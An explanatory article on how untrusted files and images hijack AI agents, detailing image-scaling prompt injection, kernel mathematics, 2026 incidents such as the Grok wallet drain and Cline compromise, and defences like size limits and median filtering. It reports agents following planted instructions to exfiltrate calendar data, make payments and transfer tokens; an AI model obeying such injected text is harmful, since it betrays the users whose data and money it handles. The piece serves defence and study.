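# How well resizing rules, previews, trust settings and sandboxes protect AI agents that read untrusted files

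## How can an untrusted file take control of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as sending an email or running a command. The model only produces text. When that text is a request to use a tool (a tool call), the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. Many agents run on multimodal models, which take images or sound as well as text, so the material they process includes screenshots, scanned contracts, photographs and web pages, much of it made by people the user has never met.

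In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the chatbot's own interface. In an indirect one, as SC Media explains, the attacker plants them in third-party data, such as a website or an email, which later enters the model's context window (the text and other input the model works from at a given moment). The model may then follow the instructions as if its user had given them, even if the user only asked for a summary.

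The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on what the user has connected to it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 consumer survey by Menlo in which 36% had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage, 27% to calendars and 20% to financial accounts.

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written database program sends the command and a customer's name to the database separately, so the database treats whatever the customer typed as a name, even if it is a command. An AI agent's software instead joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the file's contents into a single input for the language model. Akamai's *Indirect Prompt Injection*, a vendor's white paper, identifies this as the core of the problem. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give outside text less authority,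 but the labels are only more input for the model to weigh, and no fixed rule prevents a sentence in the file from having the same effect as a sentence from the user. Pictures are no safer, because a model that can read text in a photograph can also read commands written there.

AI models can often tell prompts from data, contrary to what TechRadar writes, but a case in the same article shows how this ability can fail. The security firm Salt Labs sent an email with a hidden instruction to Manus, an agent linked to a Gmail account, and Manus flagged it as malicious. The researchers concluded that Manus had still been trying to follow the instruction until a separate security mechanism stopped it. When they disguised the payload, the code ran before the warning reached the owner. A patch has since closed that hole. Models tend to treat file contents as data, but an attacker can keep looking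 for inputs on which that tendency fails. Writing for Google's security team, Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that nobody should expect to solve the problem once and move on.

### From the file to the tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to enter a photographed receipt in an expenses sheet. The photograph goes through five stages, and the usual defences act at different stages.

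1. The file as the user sees it. The user opens the photograph and sees a receipt. With a PDF or a web page, the user sees what the program displays, while white text on a white background stays in the file unnoticed.
2. Preprocessing, which covers any change the software makes to the file before the model receives it. For images this often includes downscaling, that is, reducing the image to fewer pixels. Resizing rules act here: the software can refuse oversized images instead of shrinking them, or shrink them by a safer method.
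3. What the model receives. This is the processed file, together with the user's request and the developer's instructions, and it may differ from what the user saw. A preview, meaning a display to the user of the input exactly as the model receives it, gives the user a chance to notice the difference.
4. The model's decision. The model produces the next step of the user's task, or the next step of the attacker's. Model training acts here, by making it less likely that the model follows instructions it finds in files.
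5. The tool call and its effect. A trust setting is a stored choice that lets an agent load files or call tools without asking again. An approval prompt is a question to the user before a particular action goes ahead. Both determine whether a person gets a say before the software carries out the call. A sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach, restricts what the call can achieve once it runs.

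Agent design covers both the agent's decisions and its tool calls. A developer can choose in advance which tools may run after the agent opens an untrusted file, or which parts of the system can read that file.

Which attacks a defence can work against depends on where it acts. An image-scaling attack uses an image that shows different content once preprocessing downscales it, so banning downscaling stops the attack. The ban doesn't stop white text in a PDF, which reaches the model without resizing. A limit on tool calls applies to both attacks, but only after the file has misled the model.

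### The Gemini CLI demonstration

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 report by the security firm Trail of Bits, uses Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, as its main example. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps such as calendars and email. The connection used an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. They used the default configuration for the Zapier server, which sets trust=True in Gemini CLI's settings file. With this setting, Gemini CLI runs every call to the server's tools without asking the user. Google's reply to the finding concerned this setting and is discussed with trust settings below.

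The user in the demonstration uploaded an image that looked harmless at full size. The software shrank it, and the smaller version contained written instructions. (The next section explains how sampling makes this possible.) Gemini CLI had no preview, so the user could not see the version that went to the model. The model followed the instructions and called Zapier's tools, which took data from the user's Google Calendar and emailed it to the attacker, all without an approval prompt. Sending private data to an attacker is called exfiltration.

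Two fairly ordinary product choices were just as necessary to the attack as the trick image. If the trust setting had been off, the user would have seen a question about an email they never requested, though they might still have clicked yes. The user also had to upload the attacker's image, and the attacker had to know how the target system shrank pictures. Trail of Bits worked out the shrinking method by feeding test patterns to each system, and documented the result with a video. This demonstration proves that the attack is possible but doesn't give an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion.

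The same technique worked on several other products:

- Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers, with a Gemini model behind it
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a command-line tool named llm
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

Vertex AI Studio is the most awkward of these for the user, because its interface displays the high-resolution image while the model receives the shrunken one, so even a careful user is checking the wrong image. The blog post describes data theft only for Gemini CLI, but the abstract of the researchers' later talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), mentions unauthorized tool use across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark. The abstract also names audio transformations and dithering (imitating shades with patterns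 of dots) as other preprocessing steps that an attacker could exploit.

Trail of Bits advised developers to limit the dimensions of uploads rather than downscale images. It warned against looking for the least vulnerable algorithm, since the attack is not limited to the three common ones it had studied. It also recommended showing users a preview of any transformation, especially when downscaling is unavoidable, and including previews in command-line and programming tools, where they are rare. It called secure design patterns and systematic defences the strongest protection, as they limit what any injected instruction can cause, however it arrived. The Black Hat Europe abstract gives the example of the action selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed set of actions.

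Trail of Bits added a rule that text inside an image should never start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. It is a little odd to call this a systematic defence, because a confirmation is an approval prompt and its effectiveness depends on the person answering it.

The firm looked past image resizing because earlier attacks on coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had already stolen data and run commands without trick images. Some used unsafe actions that the sandbox permitted. Others sent data through over-broad entries in a network allowlist, a list of the only addresses an agent may contact, or changed configuration files so that the approval prompt never appeared. In the same month, *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) described how the researcher Johann Rehberger was publishing one such report a day on products including ChatGPT, Cursor,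 Devin and GitHub Copilot.

### What attackers did in 2026

Those were all researchers' attacks. Evidence of real attackers arrived in 2026, and most of it concerns attempts.

In April, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. Its analysts searched Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2–3 billion pages a month, for stock phrases such as "ignore instructions". Most matches were articles about prompt injection, so the analysts had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place, then reviewed the results by hand. The genuine cases included pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and attempts to keep AI agents off a site. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, and these looked like the work of individuals experimenting. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give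 the counts behind that percentage, and the archive omits most social media. The scan also counted planted text whether or not an agent had acted on it.

By July there were more deliberate efforts. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page for a Python library, with hidden text presenting a $3 licence purchase as the fix for an error. The security company tested the page on its own agent, which had payment tools and no spending limit, and four of the 26 models it tried made the payment. A second site impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracker. It fooled two of the 26 models in some set-ups, but none when the genuine site was available for comparison. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which overstates the result, because the payments took place in a sandbox with no real money. The attacker's wallet had received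 funds, but in larger amounts than the scam's price, so they may well have come from something else.

Criminals can also buy tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invites and web pages with injected instructions. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes such tools on closed forums, from about $150 a month. One PDF looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contains an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process that text where it sits in the file. The calendar invite is more worrying because it can appear in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it, and an agent could then summarize it. Proofpoint calls the techniques "still experimental" and suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well.

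Later findings are consistent with this but don't establish how common the attacks are. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that in October the security company Barracuda analysed phishing emails that carried a lure for the reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant, but did not give the size of the campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that a study by Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's own description) in 22% of flagged MCP servers. That figure covers only servers already under suspicion.

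Counts of hidden text can be a misleading measure of attacks on AI agents. Invisible characters are a known way to hide instructions from human readers, but Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), writing for Microsoft in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe emails that used them to break up words so that spam filters would miss them. Microsoft's detections went from about 21,000 messages to over 1.3 million in a day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026), but this was not a surge in attacks on AI agents.

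The sender does not have to be a criminal. In December a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents to send back the user's login name, IP address and the agent's operating instructions. The company said this was meant to counter automated abuse and promised to stop. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) found no evidence that any agent had complied.

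Proven harm is rarer, but two cases stand out. In May an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X that led the chatbot Grok and the trading agent Bankrbot to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker had reportedly first sent Grok's wallet a membership token, which ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* says unlocked wider transfer powers. The attacker later returned about 80% of the money. The attack used a public message rather than a file, but it exploited the same weakness, because Bankrbot treated Grok's translation of a stranger's text as an order to pay.

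The other case involved Cline, a coding agent. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline had set up an AI model that could run shell commands to sort incoming issue reports on GitHub. Anybody with a GitHub account could file an issue and so put text in front of that model. Commands run in this workflow could plant files in a storage cache shared with the release system, which held the credentials for publishing the software. A researcher reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline removed the workflow only after he went public on 9 February, and then deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February someone used the credential that was still active to publish an altered version, which stayed up for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines.

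Rizwan says an attacker could have carried out the injection, while *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a specific GitHub issue with an injection in its title. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines affected may differ. Cline says the added software was legitimate and that nobody took user data. The damage was therefore mild, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute a malicious package instead.

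Neither case involved an image. The list of victims is also short for a risk that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked first for language-model applications in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP noted that recorded incidents alone would leave prompt injection outside the top ten. OWASP says fewer injections reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop them. That may be right, but the number of recorded incidents would also be low if few attackers had tried it yet.

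### Four tests of a defence

A rule against downscaling can completely block the image-scaling attack and still leave every other kind of injection open, so we have to name the attack route when we say whether a measure blocks it.

Blocking a fixed collection of old attacks is weak evidence that a defence will survive an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a bigger collection may repeat the same attack without this being obvious.

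To limit the damage when a defence fails, OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and restricting what the model may do and where its output may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Cline's issue-sorting model had read-only access to the source code, but that restriction did not cover the shared cache.

People may switch off protections because approval prompts interrupt work and a strict sandbox can block network access that a legitimate task needs. Gemini CLI could ask for approval before each tool call, but the Zapier configuration had disabled those prompts before the user uploaded anything.

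## Why can an image say something different once it is shrunk?

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with one colour. To shrink it, software chooses a colour for every pixel of a smaller grid, where each pixel stands for several in the original. For each new pixel, most methods find the matching point in the original image and take a weighted average of the pixels around it. The rule that determines the weights is called the kernel. A nearest-neighbour kernel gives all the weight to one pixel, so the software copies that pixel. A bilinear kernel normally averages the four nearest pixels. A bicubic kernel combines sixteen and gives some of them negative weights, which keeps edges sharp.

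If these small groups of pixels lie far apart in the source, the pixels between them don't affect the shrunken image, even though they make up most of what a person sees at full size. The model receives the shrunken image, so an attacker who controls the small groups can decide its content.

### How sampling goes wrong

Sampling, or reading a signal at regular intervals, can give false results even without an attacker. Suppose an image consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, in a repeating pattern of one white and three black. From a normal distance it looks dark grey. A program that shrinks it by keeping every fourth column will keep either all the white stripes or none of them, depending on where it starts, so the small image will be pure white or pure black. Engineers call this aliasing, and it happens when the detail in an image is too fine for the sampling interval.

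According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples can determine a repeating pattern only if there are at least two per repeat. With fewer, two quite different images can produce the same samples. A program that keeps one pixel in four can preserve only patterns that repeat every eight pixels or more, so it can't preserve the stripes, which repeat every four.

The usual remedy is averaging. If the program averaged each group of four columns instead of picking one, the stripes would come out grey, much as they look to a person. But the average has to include every pixel, and many kernels are too narrow to cover them all.

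### Which pixels count

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to the relation between two numbers. The scaling ratio β is the length of the source image's side divided by the length of the output's, and it is also the distance from one sampling point to the next. The kernel width σ is the width, in source pixels, of the window that the kernel covers around each point. When β is larger than σ, there are gaps between the windows. The share r of source pixels that the software uses has an upper bound:

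r ≤ (σₕ × σᵥ) / (βₕ × βᵥ)

The letters h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. If the right-hand side is above 1, the windows overlap and the software uses some pixels more than once. In one of the paper's illustrations, a bilinear kernel reduces a row of nine pixels to two, and only the third, fourth and seventh pixels affect the result.

The attacker needs the shrunken image to match the hidden target and the full-size image to still look like the harmless source. Either is easy alone, since the attacker could paste the target over the source or leave the source untouched. Both are possible together when r is small, because a few scattered pixels then control the output and the rest can stay as they were. Quiring and colleagues demonstrate this by hiding a cat in another picture, using a kernel one pixel wide. At β = 4 the cat is invisible at full size, at β = 1.3 the image is a visible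 mixture, and at β = 1 the cat can't be hidden at all.

The attack has been described as targeted aliasing, because the altered pixels form a fine pattern that coincides with the sampling points. To line the pattern up, the attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the output size, but nothing about the model.

The attacker also chooses the size of the source image, which gives them much control over β. If they double the image's width and height, the share of its pixels that a fixed kernel uses falls by three quarters. The developer chooses the kernel width, often by accepting a library's default.

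### A worked example

When software shrinks an image from 4,000 × 4,000 pixels to 1,000 × 1,000, the ratio β is 4,000 / 1,000 = 4 in both directions. Each output pixel therefore stands for a 4 × 4 block of 16 original pixels.

With a nearest-neighbour kernel, σ = 1 and the bound is (1 × 1) / (4 × 4) = 1/16. One million of the sixteen million pixels determine the whole result, and the rest can show anything without changing it.

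With a bilinear kernel, σ = 2, so the bound is (2 × 2) / (4 × 4) = 1/4. The true share can be lower because a sampling point that falls exactly on a pixel gives that pixel all the weight.

A bicubic kernel has σ = 4, so at β = 4 the bound is (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1. Every pixel is used, but that doesn't guarantee safety, because the bound ignores how much weight each pixel gets. *Introduction to Bicubic Interpolation for Implementation Engineers* (2026) explains that the common image library OpenCV places its sampling points so that the picture's centre does not shift. This puts each point in the middle of its block. Measured along one side of the block, the four pixels are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 pixels from the point.

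The bicubic formula contains an adjustable constant, which OpenCV sets to −0.75, according to Modular's *cubic_kernel*, a page of software documentation. With that value, the weight at a distance x is:

- 1.25x³ − 2.25x² + 1 for distances up to 1, which gives 0.15625 − 0.5625 + 1 = 0.59375 at x = 0.5
- −0.75 × (x³ − 5x² + 8x − 4) for distances from 1 to 2, which gives −0.75 × 0.125 = −0.09375 at x = 1.5

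The four weights along a side add up to 1, as they should. A pixel's weight in the full block is its horizontal weight times its vertical weight:

| Pixels in the 4 × 4 block | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in the centre | 0.59375 × 0.59375 ≈ 0.3525 | 1.410 |
| 8 along the edges | 0.59375 × −0.09375 ≈ −0.0557 | −0.445 |
| 4 in the corners | −0.09375 × −0.09375 ≈ 0.0088 | 0.035 |
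| All 16 | | 1.000 |

In this example, the bicubic kernel gives the central four pixels about 141% of the weight and the other twelve about −41%. Brightening the central four by 10 levels makes the output pixel about 14 levels brighter, while brightening the other twelve by 10 makes it about 4 levels darker. An attacker who changes the central pixels therefore has more influence on the output here than with a bilinear kernel, even though the bicubic kernel reads four times as many pixels.

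Even with this leverage, an attacker's changes may be noticed. Quiring and colleagues describe a case with β = 4 and σ = 4 where the attack fails because it would have to alter every pixel. That conclusion applies to a kernel that weights pixels evenly, but OpenCV's bicubic kernel weights them unevenly. At larger ratios, even the simple bound on the share of pixels used offers little reassurance. For an 8,000 × 8,000 source, the same kernel would use at most a quarter of the pixels. In the paper's user study, most attack images aimed at OpenCV and TensorFlow went unnoticed once β passed 5.

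### The same name can mean different kernels

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries: OpenCV 4.1, Pillow 6.0 (an image library for Python) and the image functions of TensorFlow 1.14, Google's machine-learning framework. OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed kernel widths of 1, 2 and 4 for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, however large the source image was. Pillow widened its kernels in proportion to β for every method except nearest-neighbour. All three libraries also offered area averaging, which gives equal weight to every pixel in a window exactly β pixels wide.

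For the 4,000-pixel image, the methods distribute their weight as follows:

| Method | Kernel width at β = 4 | Weight on the central four pixels of each block |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, OpenCV | 2 | 100% |
| Bicubic, OpenCV | 4 | 141% |
| Area averaging | 4 | 25% |
| Bilinear, Pillow | 8 | 19% |

Area averaging gives the central four pixels 4/16 of the weight, the same as any other four in the block. Pillow's bilinear kernel gives them less because its window is 8 pixels wide and extends into the neighbouring blocks. This overlap also makes the attack harder, because changing one source pixel alters several output pixels.

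The same "bilinear" setting can therefore be easy to attack in one library and hard in another. Among the frameworks covered by the 2020 paper, Caffe relied on OpenCV and PyTorch on Pillow, and both frameworks used bilinear scaling by default. A developer who moved from one to the other and kept the same setting could have changed the system's security without noticing. Calling Pillow directly was also risky, because version 6.0 used nearest-neighbour scaling unless the program specified another method.

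Narrow kernels are still used because reading every pixel takes longer, and averaging them all evenly can blur detail that a model needs to recognise an object. Skipping pixels usually does little harm with ordinary photographs, so the designers of these methods had no particular reason to worry about it.

OpenCV released version 5 in June 2026, and its current documentation, *Geometric Image Transformations*, still lists bilinear as the resize function's default method. The same page says that shrunken images generally look best with area averaging, which is also the safer method. In PyTorch's torchvision library, developers can turn on an "antialias" option. A reply in the forum thread *Torchvision.transforms.functional.resize bilinear incorrect results* suggests doing so to bring torchvision's output closer to Pillow's.

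The findings on Pillow and TensorFlow apply to the versions studied in 2020, and later releases may behave differently. Knowing a library's default is also not enough to predict how a finished product resizes images. Trail of Bits found that implementations also differ in how they align the sampling points and that some have bugs, so the firm had to test each product separately.

### From sheep and wolves to written instructions

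The attack is older than AI agents. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) aimed it at image classifiers, programs that label pictures with words such as "sheep". Classifiers of that period usually accepted only one input size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so nearly every picture had to be resized first. Shrinking a 4,000 × 4,000 image to that size gives a β of almost 18, so a fixed bilinear kernel uses little more than 1% of the source pixels.

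In their best-known example, a photograph of sheep turns into a wolf when shrunk. The photograph measured 672 × 224 pixels and the classifier took 224 × 224, so the software shrank only the width, with β = 3. When β is exactly 3, OpenCV's sampling points fall on the middle column of every three and the columns on either side get no weight, so two-thirds of the picture could still show sheep. This allows a complete change even though the ratio seems small and the bound for a bilinear kernel, (2 × 2) / (3 × 1), is above 1.

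Xiao and colleagues found that nearly all the default scaling methods in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch were vulnerable. They also tested four commercial vision services whose resizing methods were not public. Covering the plausible combinations of algorithm and size took only 150 test images and a few minutes. They then made 935 attack images from photographs of other subjects, each hiding a sheep that would appear after resizing. The Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent services labelled every image as a sheep or a goat. Microsoft Azure's results were more mixed, but it tagged over 60% of the images as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. The three Chinese companies confirmed the problem and began work on fixes, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

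These classifiers correctly labeled the images they received, because after resizing the picture did show a wolf or a sheep. This separates the attack from adversarial examples, images with small changes that exploit errors in a particular model. Resizing would deceive a more accurate model just as easily.

The attack works only when the source and output differ enough in size and the brightness is suitable. Xiao and colleagues give a white source with a black target as the worst case for an attacker, since a person would notice dark dots scattered across the white image. Cropping, blurring or rotating the image before resizing can also disturb the hidden content, although an attacker who knows about the extra step can sometimes compensate for it.

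The attack remained a research subject for several years. In August 2020 Konrad Rieck, who co-wrote *Adversarial Preprocessing*, said in a TU Braunschweig press release that nobody had yet reported a case of the attack in use. It was not especially difficult, though. Students at University College London reproduced it for coursework without consulting the original code, according to Bentham's Gaze's *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms*. Another paper, *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined weaknesses in resizing with weaknesses in the classifier.

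Researchers mostly thought image-scaling attacks would be used to change how images are labelled or how they look. Xiao and colleagues suggested that an attacker could corrupt the photographs developers use for training, get banned pictures past content filters, or write a contract that reads differently on two screens.

In August 2025, Trail of Bits exploited the resizing flaw known from 2019 to hide text meant for a language model in images. With Gemini CLI, the attack stole calendar data instead of producing a wrong label, because an agent can act on what it reads, while a classifier can only answer with a label. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes older attacks, which usually changed an object or scene, from those that reveal a written instruction.

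Zeeshan and Satti took up the idea in *Chameleon* (December 2025), reporting an attack success rate of 84.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their software revised the images in response to the model's answers. Images that stayed fixed had an average success rate of only 32.1%.

The problem remains even though many newer models no longer require one image size. Trail of Bits points out that the software around the model often still limits dimensions and shrinks any image that exceeds them. A larger output may even help an attacker who hides text in an image, because the text has to be legible after shrinking and 224 pixels leave little room for words. Trail of Bits expects phones and other small devices to be more exposed, since they more often require a fixed image size and their standard tools include weaker scaling methods.

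## Does avoiding or repairing image resizing stop the attack?

A developer can refuse images that would need shrinking, shrink them with a method that uses every pixel, repair the pixels an attacker is likely to have changed, or check for images whose content changes when they are resized. The first two defenses work very well against the attack in the last section, which hides a picture in scattered pixels. However, using every pixel does not help against a newer kind of image, whose hidden text appears whichever shrinking method the software uses.

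### Refusing large images

The program checks the width and height of each upload and rejects anything larger than the model accepts. That removes the downscaling the attack depends on.

A 2,000-pixel limit would reject most photographed receipts, because a 12-megapixel phone photograph measures about 4,000 × 3,000 pixels. The user would probably shrink the photograph in another program and try again. That program might also use an unsafe method, but the user could at least look at the result before sending it. Instead of rejecting a large picture, the software could cut it into full-resolution tiles, which avoids resizing but gives the model more to process.

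A generous size limit that still allows some shrinking offers much less protection. The attack that turned a sheep into a wolf needed a scaling ratio of only 3. Quiring and colleagues found that, in the library versions they studied, an attacker who can choose the image's size can also defeat safer-looking scaling settings. OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic methods copied a single pixel whenever the ratio was an odd whole number, as nearest-neighbour scaling does. In TensorFlow, this happened at any whole-number ratio.

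Many developers send images to a model hosted by another company, which may shrink large images after they arrive. The developer's own resizing rule does not cover that step. Gemini's API was among the systems that Trail of Bits exploited, so sending the original file does not guarantee that the model receives it at full size. Developers can still avoid unsafe shrinking by using area averaging to reduce each image below the provider's size limit before sending it. This works only if they know the limit and the provider does not resize smaller images. One way to check is to send test patterns like those Trail of Bits used to identify resizing methods. People who upload images to a finished product do not have this control.

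### Shrinking with every pixel

According to Quiring and colleagues, an ideal scaling method would read every source pixel, weight them all equally and use overlapping windows. Area averaging doesn't use overlapping windows, and Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods don't weight pixels equally, but all three are much safer than a method with a narrow fixed kernel.

Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, measured the effect of antialiasing by hiding small pictures in 1,000 photographs of 2,000 × 2,000 pixels. With TensorFlow's default resizing, the classifier Inception V3 identified the hidden picture 86.6% of the time, about as often as it recognised an ordinary photograph. Antialiasing, which makes the software sample many more pixels, reduced this to 0.3%.

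Antialiasing also blurred the images slightly, and accuracy on harmless photographs dropped from 86.9% to 85.0%. Lohn adds that it can be orders of magnitude slower on large images. For most AI agents, the delay is probably negligible compared with the running time of a large multimodal model. Quiring and colleagues' own defences, which are also far slower than nearest-neighbour scaling, took little more than a tenth as long as one pass through VGG19, an image classifier that is small by today's standards.

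The main evidence on robust scaling comes from the same 2020 study. The researchers tried to hide a randomly chosen picture in each of 600 source photographs, using scaling ratios from 2 to 10. An attack succeeded only if VGG19 recognised the hidden picture after shrinking and a person looking at the full-size image noticed only the harmless one. VGG19 nearly always recognised the hidden picture, even with Pillow, where the lowest rate was 87%. Thirty-six people judged a selection of the full-size images. They always noticed the hidden pictures aimed at Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, but missed most of those aimed at OpenCV and TensorFlow at ratios above 5.

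Pillow therefore did not keep the hidden picture from the model. It forced the attacker to change so many pixels that people could see the changes, which protects only users who look at the image. When an agent collects images from web pages, there may be nobody looking, but an attacker could then write the instruction in visible text without using the resizing attack.

Quiring and colleagues then attacked the safer methods with full knowledge of how they work. Against Pillow, they let two pixels change freely and the others by at most 10 brightness levels, to try to keep the changes from being noticed. None of the 120 attempts against bilinear resizing worked, and only one of the 120 against bicubic resizing did, but the hidden picture was plainly visible in that image.

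One attack on area averaging changed every pixel slightly, and another turned some pixels fully dark or bright. Both always got the hidden picture to the classifier, but they also always left it visible at full size. The second attack changed fewer pixels, but it still had to alter about half of them in most images and never fewer than 28%. Choosing a cover photograph that already resembled the hidden picture didn't make the attack succeed either.

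These results are strong, but the researchers hid whole photographs, and a short line of text changes much less of an image. The 36 people also did not judge the attacks on area averaging. The researchers assessed those by eye and with a numerical measure of similarity.

### Repairing the sampled pixels

A developer who can't replace an unsafe scaling method can clean the image before scaling it. Software can identify the pixels the method will read and replace each one with a value taken from its neighbours. Quiring and colleagues used the median, which is the middle value when the neighbours are put in order. Each side of their window is twice the scaling ratio, so at a ratio of 4 the window measures 8 × 8 pixels. The filter leaves out any other pixels in the window that the scaling method will read, since the attacker may have changed those too.

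The median is useful here because a few extreme values barely move it. Suppose the neighbouring pixels have brightness levels of 90, 92, 95, 96, 98, 100 and 101. Their median and average are both 96. If an attacker raises the two darkest to 255, the average rises to 143 but the median only rises to 100. To move the median far, the attacker has to change about half the pixels in the window, which causes damage people can see.

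This filter stopped every ordinary attack image. VGG19 again recognised the original subject in at least 99.6% of attack images, and its results on harmless images stayed the same about 99% of the time. Attackers who knew about the filter had little success until they could change 40% of the pixels in each window, and even changing 20% left clear traces.

The filter gets slower as the ratio grows, because each window contains more pixels. A faster version picks one neighbouring pixel at random. It takes the same time at any ratio but is less accurate, preserving the results on harmless images only 89% to 98% of the time, depending on the scaling method.

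These accuracy figures are for recognising objects, but agents often have to read documents. In an 8 × 8 window, a vertical pen stroke three pixels wide covers 24 of the 64 pixels, so the median is the colour of the paper and the stroke disappears. Area averaging would leave it as a grey line. The median filter could therefore reduce accuracy on scanned contracts and receipts far more than the published tests suggest.

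### Detecting a hidden picture

Detection leaves the image unchanged and rejects it if it looks suspicious. The operator learns that an attack is under way, and detection can protect a product whose resizing code nobody can change. But someone has to deal with the rejected files, including the harmless ones.

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes an early detector. It shrinks an image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. A harmless photograph comes back blurred, while an attack image comes back as the hidden picture. The detector also runs a filter that exposes altered pixels and examines the image's frequency spectrum, which breaks the picture down into repeating patterns of different fineness. Altered pixels at regular intervals produce peaks in that spectrum. Kim and colleagues reported that the detector was 99.8% accurate even without knowledge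 of the attacker's method, and took under 174 milliseconds per image on a personal computer.

In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) found that the original frequency check did no better than guessing on a more varied set of photographs. Ordinary pictures, such as one of a car's radiator grille, can also have frequency peaks. Their own version checks only the positions where an attack's peaks would appear, given the sampling interval. It was 100% accurate when the attack replaced the entire picture.

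Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the attack added only a small black box to the shrunken image, the best single method was about 90% accurate. A combination of two methods caught 86% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless images. At that rate, a business that handles 10,000 harmless images a day would wrongly reject 200 of them. This case is probably closer to prompt injection than a full replacement is, because a written instruction does not need the whole image. According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, the Trail of Bits researchers worked especially in an image's dark regions.

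An adaptive attacker can also fool the frequency check. Adding decoy peaks cut its accuracy from 100% to about 50%, while almost 98% of the attack images still worked, though with somewhat degraded brightness and contrast. The 2023 study recommends also comparing the image with a median-filtered copy, which should be harder to evade because the attacker would have to alter neighbouring pixels too. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on the 2020 tests of the filter, and the researchers did not run new attacks against the comparison.

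### When the attacker also exploits the model

In all these tests, the attacker wants to hide a complete second picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao et al., 2022) considers an attacker who wants to hide only the slight changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker sends the system thousands of test images and sees only the labels that come back. The attacker's program finds promising changes to the shrunken image, then works out which full-size pixels would produce them.

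The median filter is weak against this because the attacker no longer has to move the median far. In the example above, raising the 96 and the 98 to 100 moves the median from 96 to 100. Nobody would notice changes of 4 and 2 brightness levels.

The researchers tested this on photographs that OpenCV's bilinear method shrank by a ratio of 3, with a limit on how much the attacker could alter each image. The success rates were:

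| Target of the attack | 10,000 test images sent | 20,000 test images sent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 33% | 53% |
| Classifier and unprotected resizing | 74% | 90% |
| Classifier and resizing with the median filter | 39% | 67% |

Even with the filter in place, the attacker did better than against a classifier with no resizing. The three detection methods from *Decamouflage* also failed because the changes were too small to stand out. Of the five add-on defences tested, only the random filter withstood the attack. It picks a neighbour at random, so every pixel in the window has the same influence on average, which amounts to area averaging. Area averaging and Pillow's bilinear method also withstood the attack.

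Gao and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a scaling method that is safe by design rather than rely on add-ons, although switching methods can mean retraining the model. In their experiments, attacks on the classifier alone still succeeded in 53% of cases, so even perfect resizing would only have reduced the attacker's success rate to that figure. They tested whether attacks caused wrong labels, but did not test written instructions to an agent.

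### Text that appears under any method

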